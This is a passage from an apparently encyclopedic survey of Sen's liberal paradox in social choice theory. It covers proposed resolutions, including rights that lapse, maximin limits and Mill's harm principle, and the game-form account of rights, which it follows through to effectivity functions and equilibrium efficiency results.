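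Saari and Petron restate Saari's theorem that every example of the paradox based on rights and unanimity has this structure. The theorem also shows how to construct new examples. The construction starts by supposing that everyone's preferences follow the same cycle, then assigns rights so that, for each person, somebody else decides at least one link. Reversing such a link in each person's preferences makes them transitive without changing anything the rule uses.

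The recipe can produce several cycles at once. Suppose Anne ranks five states a, b, c, d, e from best to worst, while Barb and Connie both rank them c, d, e, a, b. Anne decides between b and c, Barb between a and d, and Connie between a and e. Society's preferences then form one cycle from a to b to c to d and back to a, and another from a to b to c to e and back to a.

Saari's diagnosis explains how consistent individual preferences can produce an inconsistent social ranking, but it does not show that the missing information should count. A rule that used Prude's preference between l and n would give him a say in whether Lewd may read, which Lewd's right is meant to prevent.

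### Rights that lapse when somebody strongly objects

Saari and Petron recover part of the missing information by counting the states between two others in a person's ranking. They say that a right-holder's choice of x over y imposes a strong negative externality on someone who prefers y to x and ranks at least one other state between them. They state two theorems, the second of which underlies their argument about retaliation in repeated play:

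- If a right lapses whenever using it would impose a strong negative externality, the remaining rights and the Pareto principle never produce a cycle.
- In every cycle, each person suffers at least one strong negative externality.

In the book example, each man's choice imposes strongly on the other, because Prude ranks p between n and l, the pair Lewd decides, and Lewd ranks l between p and n, the pair Prude decides. This happens because, when two people have one right each, each person agrees with every link in the cycle except the one between the pair that the other person decides. The remaining links run down the first person's ranking from one end of that pair to the other, so all the other states in the cycle lie in between.

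Both theorems need a qualification when there are more people. Suppose A ranks three states x, z, y and decides between x and y, B ranks them y, x, z and decides between y and z, and C ranks them z, y, x and decides between z and x. Their rights give x P y, y P z and z P x. Everyone who objects to a choice ranks the two states next to each other, so no right lapses and the cycle remains. The first theorem holds if the rights assignment is coherent, because every cycle must then include a unanimous preference. The second theorem holds for the right-holders in such a cycle, but may not hold for a bystander. For example, a third person who ranks the book states p, n, l dislikes both men's choices, but neither strongly.

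Saari and Petron compare their condition to everyday practice. Noise laws limit how loudly people may play music in public, but the police usually act only if someone minds enough to complain. People may normally wear a shirt of any colour, but in some cities the wrong colour signals support for a rival gang. Saari and Petron also argue that some coordination is unavoidable, because a ban on cycles makes the choices open to one person depend on what others choose. If one person's choice of x and another's choice of y must satisfy x² + y³ ≤ 1, neither can choose without regard to the other.

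It is doubtful whether this leaves a right worth having. In the book example, both rights lapse and only the shared preference for p over l remains. Society can then choose p, which forces Prude to read the book, or n, which stops Lewd from reading it. In Gibbard's wall-colour example, all four protected preferences lapse, and society can give both people the colour they reject.

Counting states is also a poor measure of strength. Suppose Ben slightly prefers Ana's walls white and would also like a biscuit, but cares a little less about the biscuit than the walls. He ranks "white walls, no biscuit" above "pink walls, biscuit", and that above "pink walls, no biscuit". If there is no biscuit, Ana's choice of pink counts as a strong imposition, because one state lies between the two he is comparing. Social states include many minor details like this, so almost any objection will be strong enough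 to cancel a right. Saari and Petron suggest refinements, such as measuring intensity directly or comparing how many people each choice hurts. Breaking a cycle requires reversing only one link, so one of the two men could keep his right.

### Limits based on who is worse off

Another way to decide which right to limit is to ask who needs their right more. This requires comparisons between people, such as whether it is better to be A in state x or B in state y. Suzumura assumes that everyone agrees on these comparisons and that each person's own preferences are consistent with them.

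Jerry Kelly's "just liberal" gives up a right to state x over state y if y is more just than x, as defined by the philosopher Patrick Suppes. Under this definition, y is more just if we can pair each person's position in y with a position in x, either their own or someone else's, so that every position in y is at least as good as its partner and at least one is better. Kelly proved that limiting rights in this way does not remove the paradox.

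An example of Suzumura's shows why. A and B have the same rankings as Blau's two meddlers, but B has a disability and is worse off than A in every state. From best to worst, the eight positions are

A in w, A in x, A in y, A in z, B in y, B in z, B in w, B in x.

A has a right to x over y. Moving from x to y would help B but would lower the better of the two positions, so y is not more just than x in Suppes's sense, and A keeps the right. B keeps the right to z over w for the same reason. A and B both still prefer y to z and w to x, so the original cycle remains, with x ranked above y, y above z, z above w, and w above x.

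Suzumura replaced Suppes's test with the maximin principle associated with Rawls, which ranks states by how well off the worst-off person is. A right to x over y lapses if the worst-off person in y is at least as well off as the worst-off person in x. A loses the right to x over y because B is better off in y. B keeps the right to z over w, which excludes w, and unanimity excludes x and z. Society chooses y, the best state for B.

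The maximin condition is always compatible with the Pareto principle. A right is kept only if it improves the worst position, and a change that everybody prefers improves that position too. A cycle is therefore impossible, because every step would improve the worst position and yet the last would return to the starting point. Suzumura also warns against ignoring comparisons of people's positions when they are available. When A was the liberal who discounted some preferences, society could choose x, which is B's worst state and the least just of the four by the maximin standard.

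However, the condition protects very little liberty. If Ana is better off than Ben and he does not care about her walls, her choice of colour leaves the worst position unchanged, so she loses her right to choose. A society that assigned no rights and ranked states only by their worst position would satisfy both Suzumura's condition and the Pareto principle. The result does more to reconcile unanimity with justice than to protect a private sphere. *Justice-constrained libertarian claims and pareto efficient collective decisions* (1985), by Gaertner, reports mostly negative results for limits of this kind and recommends combining them with a restriction on individual rankings.

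### Is an act private if other people mind?

In a 1971 comment, Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham rejected the way Sen had set up the problem. They argued that if Lewd's reading upsets Prude, it has an external effect and is not purely private. Liberalism, as they understood it, protects acts that do not affect others, so it gives Lewd no claim that could conflict with the Pareto principle. Saari and Petron lean the same way, suggesting that discussions of the paradox should emphasise the "rights of the victims".

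Sen replied that this would make rights redundant. If a right applies only when nobody else minds, the strong Pareto principle already gives its holder the same result. People need a right to read a book or practise a religion when their neighbours disapprove. Sen's reply seems decisive against treating every objection as an external effect that cancels a right, since the most intolerant neighbour would then determine how much liberty everyone else had. But some external effects clearly should limit what people do. Saari and Petron mention smoking in restaurants, which non-smokers suffered for a long time before they gained enough power to resist.

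John Stuart Mill distinguished damage to people's interests from a mere preference that someone else act differently. Smoke damages a diner's lungs, whereas Lewd's reading only displeases Prude. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (Green, 2019) turns this distinction into a formal rule. A group may make a change if all its members like it at least as much as the status quo, at least one prefers it, and it does not damage any outsider's interests. The rule permits every change that the whole community supports, and some that outsiders oppose.

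Green then finds conditions under which the rule permits only changes that nobody opposes. One condition is that people are not paternalistic, meaning that they accept any change that leaves their own interests unharmed and that everyone else accepts. If only one person is outside the group, that person will therefore accept the change too, and nobody will oppose it. Prude is paternalistic in this sense if his interests concern only what he reads himself, because he objects to a move from n to l even though it leaves those interests unharmed and pleases Lewd.

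Green needs further assumptions when there are several outsiders. Suppose two people want to turn a dial up and two want to turn it down, but for each person the opposite change would be in their interest. Either pair can turn the dial the way they want without harming the other pair's interests, so Mill's rule permits every change, even though no change has everyone's support.

Mill's distinction gives Sen a better answer to Hillinger and Lapham than a right to do anything one calls private would, but it does not settle what people's interests are. Green points out that if every preference created a corresponding interest, Mill's principle would become the Pareto principle.

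### Secure freedom and different descriptions

Tolerant neighbours may not be enough for someone who wants freedom that doesn't depend on their goodwill. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a republican account of freedom as non-domination, in which people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily. A slave whose master always leaves him alone is not free in this sense. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* (2004), Christian List sketches a formal version of Pettit's idea and argues that it closely resembles Sen's minimal liberalism, and so conflicts with the weak Pareto principle when the rule must handle every profile of preferences.

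List also argues that restricting preferences does not easily solve the republican version. If Lewd may read only as long as Prude does not become a meddler, Lewd's freedom depends on Prude's attitude, and republicans object to that kind of dependence. A liberal might accept rights that are secure only under likely preferences, but a republican has more reason to protect fewer matters and to protect them whatever other people come to want.

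All these proposals assume that people agree about what the social states are. Chung (2018), in *The Impossibility of Liberal Rights in a Diverse World*, drops that assumption by giving each person a perspective as well as a preference ranking. Ana may see two states as differing only in the colour of her walls, while Ben sees one of them as spoiling a historic house that belongs to the whole town. They then disagree about whose choice it is, not only about the colour. Chung finds that as people's perspectives become more diverse, a social choice that respects everyone's basic rights can quickly become impossible. This result runs against a hope, mentioned in Mapping Ignorance, that such diversity might soften the paradox.

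## Rights as permitted actions in a game

Ana and Ben can disagree about whether a choice is private because Sen's rights apply to pairs of complete social states, which they may describe differently. In his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick objected that rights do not rank social states. A right lets its holder settle some matter, and society then chooses among the states that remain.

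In an example that Suzumura quotes, Nozick has a right to live in either New York or Massachusetts. If he chooses Massachusetts, the social states in which he lives in New York are no longer available, so society has no reason to rank them. Exercising a right in this way "fixes some features of the world", and society needs a ranking only if those features leave something to decide. In Nozick's account, his actual choice limits society, whereas in Sen's the limit is Nozick's preference between two complete social states.

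On this view, rights over different matters cannot together rule out every state. If Ana paints her walls pink and Ben paints his white, the resulting state is (pink, white), whatever either of them thinks of the combination. Nozick called such rights "co-possible", meaning that everyone can exercise them at the same time.

### Game forms and permitted strategies

Peter Gärdenfors in 1981, Robert Sugden in 1985, and Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura in 1992 developed this idea into a formal account of rights. They used game forms, or closely related descriptions of what people have the power to bring about. Gibbard had introduced the game form in 1973, in work on voting. It consists of

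- a set of players;
- a set of strategies for each player;
- a set of feasible outcomes;
- an outcome function, which gives one outcome for every combination of strategies.

A strategy is a player's complete plan for every situation they may face. A game form contains no preferences, and adding them turns it into a game.

We describe a right by specifying which strategies are permissible. The holder may use any of them, and other people must not block or punish that choice. Nozick may live in New York or Massachusetts, so nobody else may force him at gunpoint to live in New York or harass him for living in Massachusetts.

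A person's permissible actions can also depend on what someone else has done. In an example from the 1992 article, which Suzumura reprints, a host may or may not invite a guest to a party. The guest may plan to accept or decline any invitation, but must stay at home if none comes. Forcing a way in with a gun is not a permissible strategy. A modeller could instead include it as a possible strategy, with an outcome function under which the guest goes to prison.

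A game form does not have to describe rights. It can also describe a conflict between two mafia families whose strategies include murder and arson. As with decisiveness, the connection with liberty comes from how we interpret the model. In this approach, as *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights* (McQuillin and Sugden, 2009) summarizes it, a legitimate action is one that conforms to the rules, which need not be morally justified.

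The game-form account also covers rights that give their holders nothing to choose. The right not to be arrested without a warrant restricts what the police may do, whatever the holder wants. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura imagine a Hindu who wants the government to execute him for his religion so that he becomes a martyr. The execution would violate his right even though he prefers it. Decisiveness cannot express such a right because under it the holder's preference settles the matter.

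The single copy in Sen's book example causes a problem here, as it did for Gibbard's lists of features. A game form needs an outcome for every combination of strategies, and the example has none for the case where both men choose to read. Pattanaik and Xu treat the example as an allocation problem, in which a planner gives a single object to one person or to nobody. Parikh (2025) also notes in *A Model for the Capability Approach* that the two men's choices are not independent. This flaw in the example does not affect Sen's theorem, because the same contradiction arises when Ana and Ben each paint their own room.

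### Effectivity

People rarely control the whole outcome, but they can often limit it. A person is effective for a set of outcomes if they have a strategy that keeps the outcome within that set, whatever everyone else does. *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights* (Peleg, 1998) applies the idea to two people who each own a white shirt and a blue one. The four outcomes are ww, wb, bw and bb, with person 1's colour first.

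Person 1 can keep the outcome within {ww, wb} by wearing white, or within {bw, bb} by wearing blue. Person 2 can keep it within {ww, bw} by wearing white, or within {wb, bb} by wearing blue. Neither can guarantee a particular outcome alone, but together they can bring about any of the four.

As Peleg and Peters (2010) explain in *Constitutions, effectivity functions, and game forms*, Gärdenfors defined a group's right to a set of states as a legal entitlement to have the final state lie in that set. If a game form gives different people these powers, the powers can never contradict one another. Suppose person 1 has a strategy that guarantees one set and person 2 has a strategy that guarantees another. If they use both strategies at once, the outcome must lie in both sets, so the sets share at least one state.

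The order in which people act can change their powers. If person 2 chooses after seeing person 1's shirt, person 2 can wear the same colour and is therefore effective for {ww, bb}. The right to choose one's own shirt does not include a power to make the two shirts match, so Peleg does not accept that this procedure represents the right.

Decisiveness can give one person the power to determine whether the two shirts match. Suppose person 1 wants them to match and is decisive over both pairs of states that differ only in person 1's shirt. Society must then reject bw in favour of ww, and wb in favour of bb. The shirts have to match, even if person 2 wants them to differ. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura object that nobody who claims a right to choose their own shirt is claiming this power.

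However, effectivity leaves out some information that matters for rights. McQuillin and Sugden describe a mineowner who wants the workers to attend a particular church. Under one set of rules, a worker who takes a job can agree to attend, and can then stop only with the owner's consent. Under another, the worker remains free to stay away whatever the contract says. Under both, the worker alone can stay unemployed and choose whether to attend, the owner alone can refuse to hire, and the two together can bring about any outcome. So the effectivity is the same, but only the first set of rules lets the worker sign away religious freedom.

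A game form could distinguish the two sets of rules, but McQuillin and Sugden think game forms often contain too much detail. A game form for free contract, for example, would have to list every offer and counter-offer the parties could make. They propose an intermediate description, which also records what people can still do after making an agreement. Deb (2004), in *Rights as alternative game forms*, distinguishes protocol, autonomy and power as three dimensions of rights, and identifies a condition under which effectivity captures everything about a game form that is relevant to them.

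### Two people choose white shirts

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura used the shirts to argue that Sen's condition conflicts with the ordinary idea of a right. In Pattanaik and Xu's version of the example, the rankings from best to worst are

1: ww, bb, wb, bw

2: wb, bw, ww, bb.

Person 1 wants to match and person 2 wants to differ. They choose at the same time, and neither knows anything about the other's preferences. The table shows how each person ranks the outcomes.

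| | 2 wears white | 2 wears blue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wears white | ww: first for 1, third for 2 | wb: third for 1, first for 2 |
| 1 wears blue | bw: fourth for 1, second for 2 | bb: second for 1, fourth for 2 |

Suppose both people are cautious and follow the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. For person 1, the worst result is wb (ranked third) when wearing white and bw (ranked fourth) when wearing blue, so person 1 wears white. For person 2, the worst result is ww (ranked third) when wearing white and bb (ranked fourth) when wearing blue, so person 2 also wears white. The outcome is ww.

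Now suppose person 2's right is to be decisive over wb and ww, which differ only in person 2's shirt. Person 2 prefers wb, so society must not end up at ww when wb is available. The outcome, ww, violates this right, yet person 2 put on the white shirt freely and nobody interfered.

Free choice can also violate Sen's condition if person 2 is given the other pair, bw and bb. If we exchange white and blue for person 1 throughout the two rankings, the same reasoning leads person 1 to wear blue and person 2 to wear white. The outcome is then bw, although person 2 now prefers bb to bw.

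The argument does not depend on people being cautious either. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura point out that one can construct a similar example for any rule of choice under uncertainty. The argument works because person 2 must choose a colour without knowing which pair of states the choice is between. If person 2 knew that person 1 was wearing white, person 2 would clearly choose blue.

Sen could reply that person 2 has still missed something of value, since they would rather be wearing the other shirt. In his terms, the opportunity aspect of liberty has suffered even though the process aspect has not. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura accept that we may regret person 2's lack of foresight, but deny that a wrong guess violates anybody's right. This seems correct for shirts, since it would be very strange to claim that the state had violated someone's rights by letting them choose the wrong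 one.

The problem arises only when the holder's preference depends on what others do. If person 2 preferred blue whatever person 1 wore, blue would have both a better worst result and a better best result than white, so both a cautious and an optimistic person would choose it. Gibbard's second condition protects unconditional preferences of this kind. Sen's decisiveness also applies to conditional preferences, where it can differ from freedom of choice.

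The shirt example also changes how we should interpret Gibbard's first result, in which one person wants to match, the other wants to differ, and their rights together exclude every state. Peleg proves that no game form giving people just the powers they have in the shirt example has a Nash equilibrium for preferences of this kind, so for every pair of strategies, at least one person could do better by changing their own. The two people may therefore keep wanting to change clothes, but their rights do not contradict each other, because at any moment each is wearing something they chose.

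### Global and local decisiveness

Pattanaik and Xu trace the conflict to how Sen's condition treats sets of more than two states. They call his condition global decisiveness because it applies to every set that contains both of the states concerned, whereas local decisiveness applies only when those two states are the only ones available.

Local decisiveness fits the shirt example. If person 1 owns only a white shirt and person 2 knows it, person 2 chooses between exactly two states, ww and wb, and will wear blue, as local decisiveness requires. When person 1 also owns a blue shirt, all four states are available and local decisiveness requires nothing, so the outcome ww does not violate it.

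To get from local to global decisiveness, we must also assume that if society chooses x and rejects y when only those two are available, it rejects y from every larger set that contains x. This is a weak form of a standard condition of rational choice, and it is reasonable for a planner who ranks the states and picks the best one available. But in the shirt example no planner chooses the outcome. The result is wb when person 1 has one shirt and ww when person 1 has two. Both people act sensibly each time, and the idea of a right does not require their separate choices to produce the outcomes that one consistent person would choose.

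Pattanaik and Xu also find a deeper difficulty. Suppose the two people become optimistic, and each chooses the shirt that could lead to the outcome they like most. Person 1 still wears white, hoping for ww, but person 2 now wears blue, hoping for wb, so the outcome is wb. A social choice rule must give the same result whenever the preferences and available states are the same, as they are here, so it cannot produce ww in the first case and wb in the second. Pattanaik and Xu leave open the possibility of adding people's ways of choosing to the information the rule uses.

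The diagnosis convincingly explains the shirt example, but local decisiveness would be a poor replacement for Sen's condition. It does not cover the normal case in which both people have a choice. It also removes Sen's contradiction too easily. At the book profile, Prude's right would apply when only n and p were available, but if l were also available, society could choose p and make him read. Geist called this move cheating. Even local decisiveness can conflict with free choice if people are badly informed. If person 1 has only a white shirt but person 2 does not know this, a cautious person 2 will still wear white, and society will be at ww when the only alternative was wb.

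### Which actions should people be free to take?

A game form describes a right after somebody has decided which strategies are permissible. Sen's 1992 reply centred on this point. Suzumura and Yoshihara (2008), in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, quote his warning that "we must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'". Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura had acknowledged the importance of how society selects the permissible strategies, but set the question aside. Sen argued that answering it would reveal the connection with his own approach, because we decide what people may do partly by considering which outcomes we want to protect.

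In Suzumura and Yoshihara's example, a smoker and a non-smoker share a train compartment. The railway company can let the smoker smoke freely, in which case the non-smoker may stay or leave, or it can require the smoker to ask the non-smoker's permission. The smoker most wants to smoke alone and least wants to go without smoking. The non-smoker most wants clean air and would rather leave than breathe smoke. Under the first rule, the smoker smokes and the non-smoker leaves. Under the second, the non-smoker refuses permission and both stay in clean air.

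Both rules give each passenger a set of permitted actions, and the idea of a game form gives no reason to prefer one rule to the other. To choose between them, the company has to compare the claim to smoke with the claim to breathe clean air, which means considering what happens to the passengers. Sen's reply is strong here because Nozick's account explains how people exercise a right to smoke, but not whether they should have one.

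People may care about how an outcome comes about as well as what it is. In an example of Suzumura's, a father either divides a cake equally among three children or lets them discuss it and divide it themselves. Even if the children also settle on equal shares, only the second method gives them a right to take part in the decision. Suzumura therefore includes the procedure in the description of a social state, so that people's preferences can take it into account. Society first selects a game form based on these wider preferences, and people then play the game. Suzumura and Yoshihara identify conditions under which a democratic procedure can make that selection.

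Sen also argued that having a right does not always mean having direct control. A Hindu may have a right to be cremated according to Hindu rites, but cannot exercise it after death. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura accept this and allow someone else to act as the holder would have chosen. This extension is reasonable, but it requires knowing what the holder would have wanted, so in such cases the two approaches are closer than the contrast between preferences and actions suggests.

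### Punishment and motives

Pattanaik helped to develop the game-form account, but he and Xu later argued that its supporters had overlooked a problem with punishment. A right to practise one's religion would be worth little if an employer could fire people for exercising it. The right forbids firing a Muslim employee because she is a Muslim, but it does not forbid firing her for other reasons. A list of permitted actions cannot capture this difference because it leaves out the reasons for an action.

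Suppose an employee chooses between Hinduism and Islam, and her employer, knowing her choice, decides whether to fire her. If firing her is permissible whichever religion she chooses, the employer may fire her just for being a Hindu. If it is impermissible in both cases, the employer may not fire her even for laziness.

One remedy is to treat "firing her for her religion" and "firing her for laziness" as different actions, and permit only the second. This gives the right answer, but only by writing the motive into the description of the action. Pattanaik and Xu also consider judging whole plans instead of single actions. The employer has four:

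| If she practises Hinduism | If she practises Islam | Is the plan permissible? |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Fire | Yes |
| Keep | Keep | Yes |
| Fire | Keep | No |
| Keep | Fire | No |

The two forbidden plans are those in which whether she keeps her job depends on her religion. The table doesn't list motives, but Pattanaik and Xu point out that we still infer one from what the employer would have done if she had chosen differently, which can be hard to establish. If she practises Hinduism and loses her job, the events are the same under the plans in the first and third rows, although only one of those plans violates her right.

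Many rights do not raise this difficulty. If A owes B 50 dollars and B is entitled to repayment on demand, A must pay when B asks, and A's reasons for refusing are irrelevant. An arrest without a warrant is wrong whatever the police intended. The problem mainly affects rights to do something without suffering for it, such as practising a religion or criticising the government. These include many of the freedoms that liberals care about most, so the limitation is serious. Addressing it requires a richer description of actions rather than a return to decisiveness, since Sen's condition doesn't mention the employer's motives either.

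Preferences can also matter in determining whether somebody has violated a right. Pattanaik and Xu imagine a traditional society that has just given women the right to go out unescorted. A wife decides whether to go out. If she does, her husband decides whether to punish her, although the law forbids such punishment. Higher numbers in the table mean a better result for the person concerned.

| | Husband | Wife who prefers staying in | Wife who prefers going out |
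|---|---|---|---|
| She stays at home | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| She goes out and he punishes her | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| She goes out and he does not | 60 | 40 | 120 |

In both cases the husband would punish his wife for going out, since he prefers 80 to 60, and she stays at home. The wife who prefers going out stays in only because she fears punishment, and Pattanaik and Xu conclude that her husband has violated her right. The other wife would stay at home even if punishment were impossible. Her husband has adopted a forbidden plan, but they do not think she could plausibly complain to a court of an actual violation. They see only a potential violation, which would become actual if her preferences changed.

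Someone who shares Pettit's republican view of freedom would disagree about the contented wife. Her husband is ready to punish her, so she is safe only as long as she wants what he wants. On that view, the forbidden plan is enough to make her unfree, whatever her preferences. Pattanaik and Xu's test better identifies who has been injured, but the republican view explains why the law should restrain the husband before his wife wants to leave the house.

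## Whether free exercise of rights leads to efficient outcomes

Describing rights as permitted actions does not by itself reconcile them with the Pareto principle. The economists who developed the game-form account wanted to describe rights more accurately. *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) points out that they did not claim this would resolve Sen's impossibility. Rights under a game form always leave at least one possible state, but everyone may still prefer a different outcome to the one that results.

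To find out when this happens, we need to predict what people will do. Most of the literature assumes that they reach a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which nobody can get an outcome they prefer by changing only their own strategy.

### Freely chosen but inefficient outcomes

The wall-colour profile has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. When A and B choose at the same time, the only equilibrium is wy (A's colour first), although both prefer yw. The outcome is therefore Pareto-dominated, even though nobody has interfered with anyone's permitted actions.

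Suzumura and Yoshihara explain that *Game Forms, Rights, and the Efficiency of Social Outcomes* (Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini, 1997) distinguishes two versions of the liberal paradox for game forms. In the strong paradox, every equilibrium outcome at some preference profile is Pareto inefficient, while in the weak paradox at least one is. The wall colours example illustrates the strong paradox, since its only equilibrium is inefficient.

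The weak paradox does not require anyone to meddle. Peleg uses one of the three economists' propositions to show that if two people can each exclude the same state, whatever everyone else does, then at some preference profile the game has an equilibrium whose outcome is Pareto-dominated. Suppose that Ana and Ben both want both rooms pink and are indifferent among the other three states. If both paint their walls white, neither gains by switching to pink alone, so white walls in both rooms are an equilibrium, although both people would prefer two pink rooms. This is a much milder failure than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because Ana and Ben could talk and agree to paint both rooms pink, and neither would then have a reason to break the agreement.

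The strong paradox depends on the rules as well as on people's powers. Suppose A and B can each sign an agreement instead of simply choosing a colour. If both sign, A's walls will be yellow and B's will be white. If only A signs, A's walls will be white, and if only B signs, B's walls will be yellow.

| | B paints white | B paints yellow | B signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paints white | ww | wy | wy |
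| A paints yellow | yw | yy | yy |
| A signs | ww | wy | yw |

With this option, each person acting alone can still guarantee only the colour of their own walls. But there is now an equilibrium in which both sign and the outcome is yw. If A withdrew, the outcome would be wy or yy, and A likes both less than yw. If B withdrew, it would be wy or ww, and B likes both less than yw.

The old equilibrium also remains, because signing has no effect unless both people sign. The agreement therefore removes the strong paradox at this profile but leaves the weak one. It also relies on rules that make both people paint as agreed, so Sen's worry about policing private conduct still applies.

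### When an equilibrium exists

No agreement of this kind solves the matching problem, in which A wants the same colour as B and B wants a different one. Peleg's result about the shirts implies that this problem has no equilibrium in definite colours under any rules that leave A's and B's powers unchanged.

The proof uses an effectivity function, which lists the sets of states within which each person or group can keep the outcome. A game form represents the function if it gives everyone exactly the listed powers. Suppose that every group can at least keep the outcome within the set of all states, and that everyone acting together can bring about any state. Peleg proved that a representation then exists if and only if the effectivity function satisfies two conditions:

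- Monotonicity: a group that can keep the outcome within a set can also keep it within any larger set.
- Superadditivity: if two groups with no members in common can keep the outcome within B₁ and B₂ respectively, then together they can keep it within the states that B₁ and B₂ share.

Superadditivity implies that a group never loses a power by gaining a member. Peleg acknowledges that real rights sometimes violate this. A taxi driver may smoke when alone in the car, for example, but a passenger can object. Peleg regards such conflicts as marginal and usually assumes that they do not occur.

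The matching game has no equilibrium under any representation of A's and B's powers over their own walls. Suppose it had one in which the colours match. A has no power to guarantee a match, so B must have some reply to A's strategy that makes the colours differ. B would switch to that reply, because B prefers both states in which the colours differ to both in which they match. If the colours differed in the supposed equilibrium, A would have a reason to switch by the same argument with the roles reversed.

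The usual remedy in game theory is to let people randomise. If A cares only about matching B's colour and B only about differing from A's, and each tosses a fair coin to choose, neither can improve their chances by choosing another way. This requires people to have preferences over lotteries as well as states, and one of them will still regret the result after painting. Peleg suggests that if lotteries are impossible, society can amend its constitution.

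In *Nash Consistent Representation of Constitutions* (2002), Peleg, Peters and Storcken identified exactly which constitutions can be represented by a game that has a Nash equilibrium for every profile of preferences. A later survey, *Representations of Political Power Structures by Strategically Stable Game Forms* (2017), gives the condition. Call a set of states open to a person if everyone else, acting together, cannot guarantee an outcome outside it. A monotonic and superadditive effectivity function has such a representation if and only if, whenever we pick one open set for each person, these sets have at least one state in common.

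The two-room example fails this test. The set {ww, yy} is open to A because B cannot force the colours to differ, and {wy, yw} is open to B because A cannot force them to match, but the two sets have no state in common. The same argument applies whenever two people each choose independently between at least two options, as private rights normally allow.

The marriage example passes the test. Suppose that Edwin, Angelina and the judge may each stay single, and that Angelina may marry either man if he agrees. The only state the two men can impose on Angelina is the one in which she stays single, so every set open to her contains that state. Every set open to Edwin also contains it, because Angelina and the judge can bring it about without him, and the same reasoning applies to the judge. The survey's informal summary is that rights must be "weak", meaning that they exclude only a few states.

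### When equilibria are efficient

A constitution that passes the test also avoids the strong paradox under suitable rules. Another theorem in *Representations of Political Power Structures by Strategically Stable Game Forms* shows that it has a representation with an equilibrium at every preference profile. In this representation, each equilibrium outcome has a Pareto-efficient equilibrium outcome that everyone likes at least as much.

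It is much harder to ensure that every equilibrium is efficient. A game form is called acceptable if it has an equilibrium at every profile and all its equilibria are Pareto efficient. One example is the kingmaker game, in which one person chooses which of two others will be king, and the king then picks any state. Any equilibrium outcome must be the king's favourite, so no other state can be better for everybody. But none of the three people can exclude any state alone, so the game gives nobody an individual right.

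The survey proves that if a constitution has an acceptable representation, it cannot give two people the power to exclude at least one state each. Suppose A could exclude x and B could exclude y. These must be different states, because a state that both could exclude would lead to the same failure as Ana and Ben's white walls. For the same reason, no group without A can exclude x, so the set {x} is open to A. Likewise, {y} is open to B. The two sets do not overlap, so some profile has no equilibrium, which contradicts the assumption that the constitution has an acceptable representation. This result is the closest analogue of Sen's theorem for game forms. If two people can each exclude even one state, then under any rules some profile has either no equilibrium or an inefficient one.

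Peleg also proved a result about Sen's original rights. If a social choice rule respects Sen's minimal liberalism and chooses x alone whenever x is everybody's first choice, then no game form has equilibrium outcomes that match the rule's choices for every preference profile and every set of available states. Such rules exist, since the second requirement is weaker than the Pareto principle, but a society could not rely on people's strategic choices to carry them out.

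Yoshihara (2005) surveys the same literature and reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Some game forms satisfy plausible liberal criteria, always have an equilibrium and can reach efficient states in equilibrium. In that sense, Yoshihara argues, liberal values and the Pareto principle are generally compatible under game forms, but not under Sen's approach.

Suzumura and Yoshihara prove that a liberal game form can have an equilibrium at every preference profile, with at least one efficient outcome among the equilibria. How reassuring this is depends on whether one accepts their definition of liberal, which requires only that everybody can exclude at least one state. Their proof gives everyone the power to insist on one fixed state. If that state is white walls in both rooms, Ana can always insist on it, but she cannot paint her own walls pink without Ben's consent. A right to refuse a change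 is valuable when the change is a marriage, but here it gives Ben a veto over what Ana does in her own room.

### Conferring rights in the first place

Someone has to adopt even the best set of rules. Peleg treats a constitution as the product of past politics, and the constitution in force determines how people may legally change it. Michael Farrell, whom Gotoh and colleagues quote, suggested that society should not choose between states that differ only in a private matter. But he recognised that people would disagree about which matters to leave to individuals, and thought this was "likely to remain a major political issue".

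Suzumura and Yoshihara model that dispute. People rank pairs (x, γ), where x is an outcome and γ is the game form that produced it. For example, a train passenger may prefer clean air under a rule that lets her refuse permission to smoke over clean air that depends on the smoker's kindness. A pair is available only if x is an equilibrium outcome of γ, given people's preferences over outcomes. An "extended constitution function" combines everyone's rankings of the pairs into a social ranking, and society adopts the game form in a top-ranked pair.

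Suzumura and Yoshihara require this function to satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions that apply to pairs instead of outcomes. They begin with self-interested people. These people rank outcomes under the same game form by their own tastes, and if two game forms lead to the same outcome, they prefer the one that gives them more power.

If the function has to work for all such rankings, Arrow's problem returns, and one person's ranking determines which game forms society chooses. A constitution should not change with every change of taste, so the function should also choose rules that remain best whatever preferences over outcomes people later have. If it must do this too, the game forms it chooses always include those that let that same person dictate the outcome.

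Assuming that people care about having rights resolves the problem. Suppose that everyone, except perhaps one person i, strictly prefers any game form in which nobody other than i is powerless to any game form in which they themselves are powerless, whatever the outcomes. Suzumura and Yoshihara prove that there is then a function that satisfies Arrow's conditions and always selects liberal game forms with an equilibrium at every profile and at least one efficient outcome among the equilibria. If everyone also ranks the game forms in which nobody other than i is powerless without regard to their outcomes, society can choose one game form in advance.

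This possibility result depends mostly on the assumption about attitudes, and Suzumura and Yoshihara say that clever design of the procedure is not enough. The theorem also doesn't settle which rule the railway company should choose. It rules out giving either passenger complete control, but the rule that lets the smoker smoke freely and the one that requires permission both count as liberal. Under the permission rule, the only outcome the smoker can guarantee is clean air, by not smoking. Which rule society adopts, if it adopts either, depends on how the passengers rank them.

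Suzumura argues that Sen's impossibility comes back both when people exercise the rights a game form gives them and when society first decides which rights to confer. The equilibrium results support his claim about exercising rights, at least for independent private choices. His claim about conferring rights seems weaker. In his model with Yoshihara, the obstacle is the general difficulty of combining people's rankings, and it can disappear if people value their rights enough.

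### Mueller's constitutional argument

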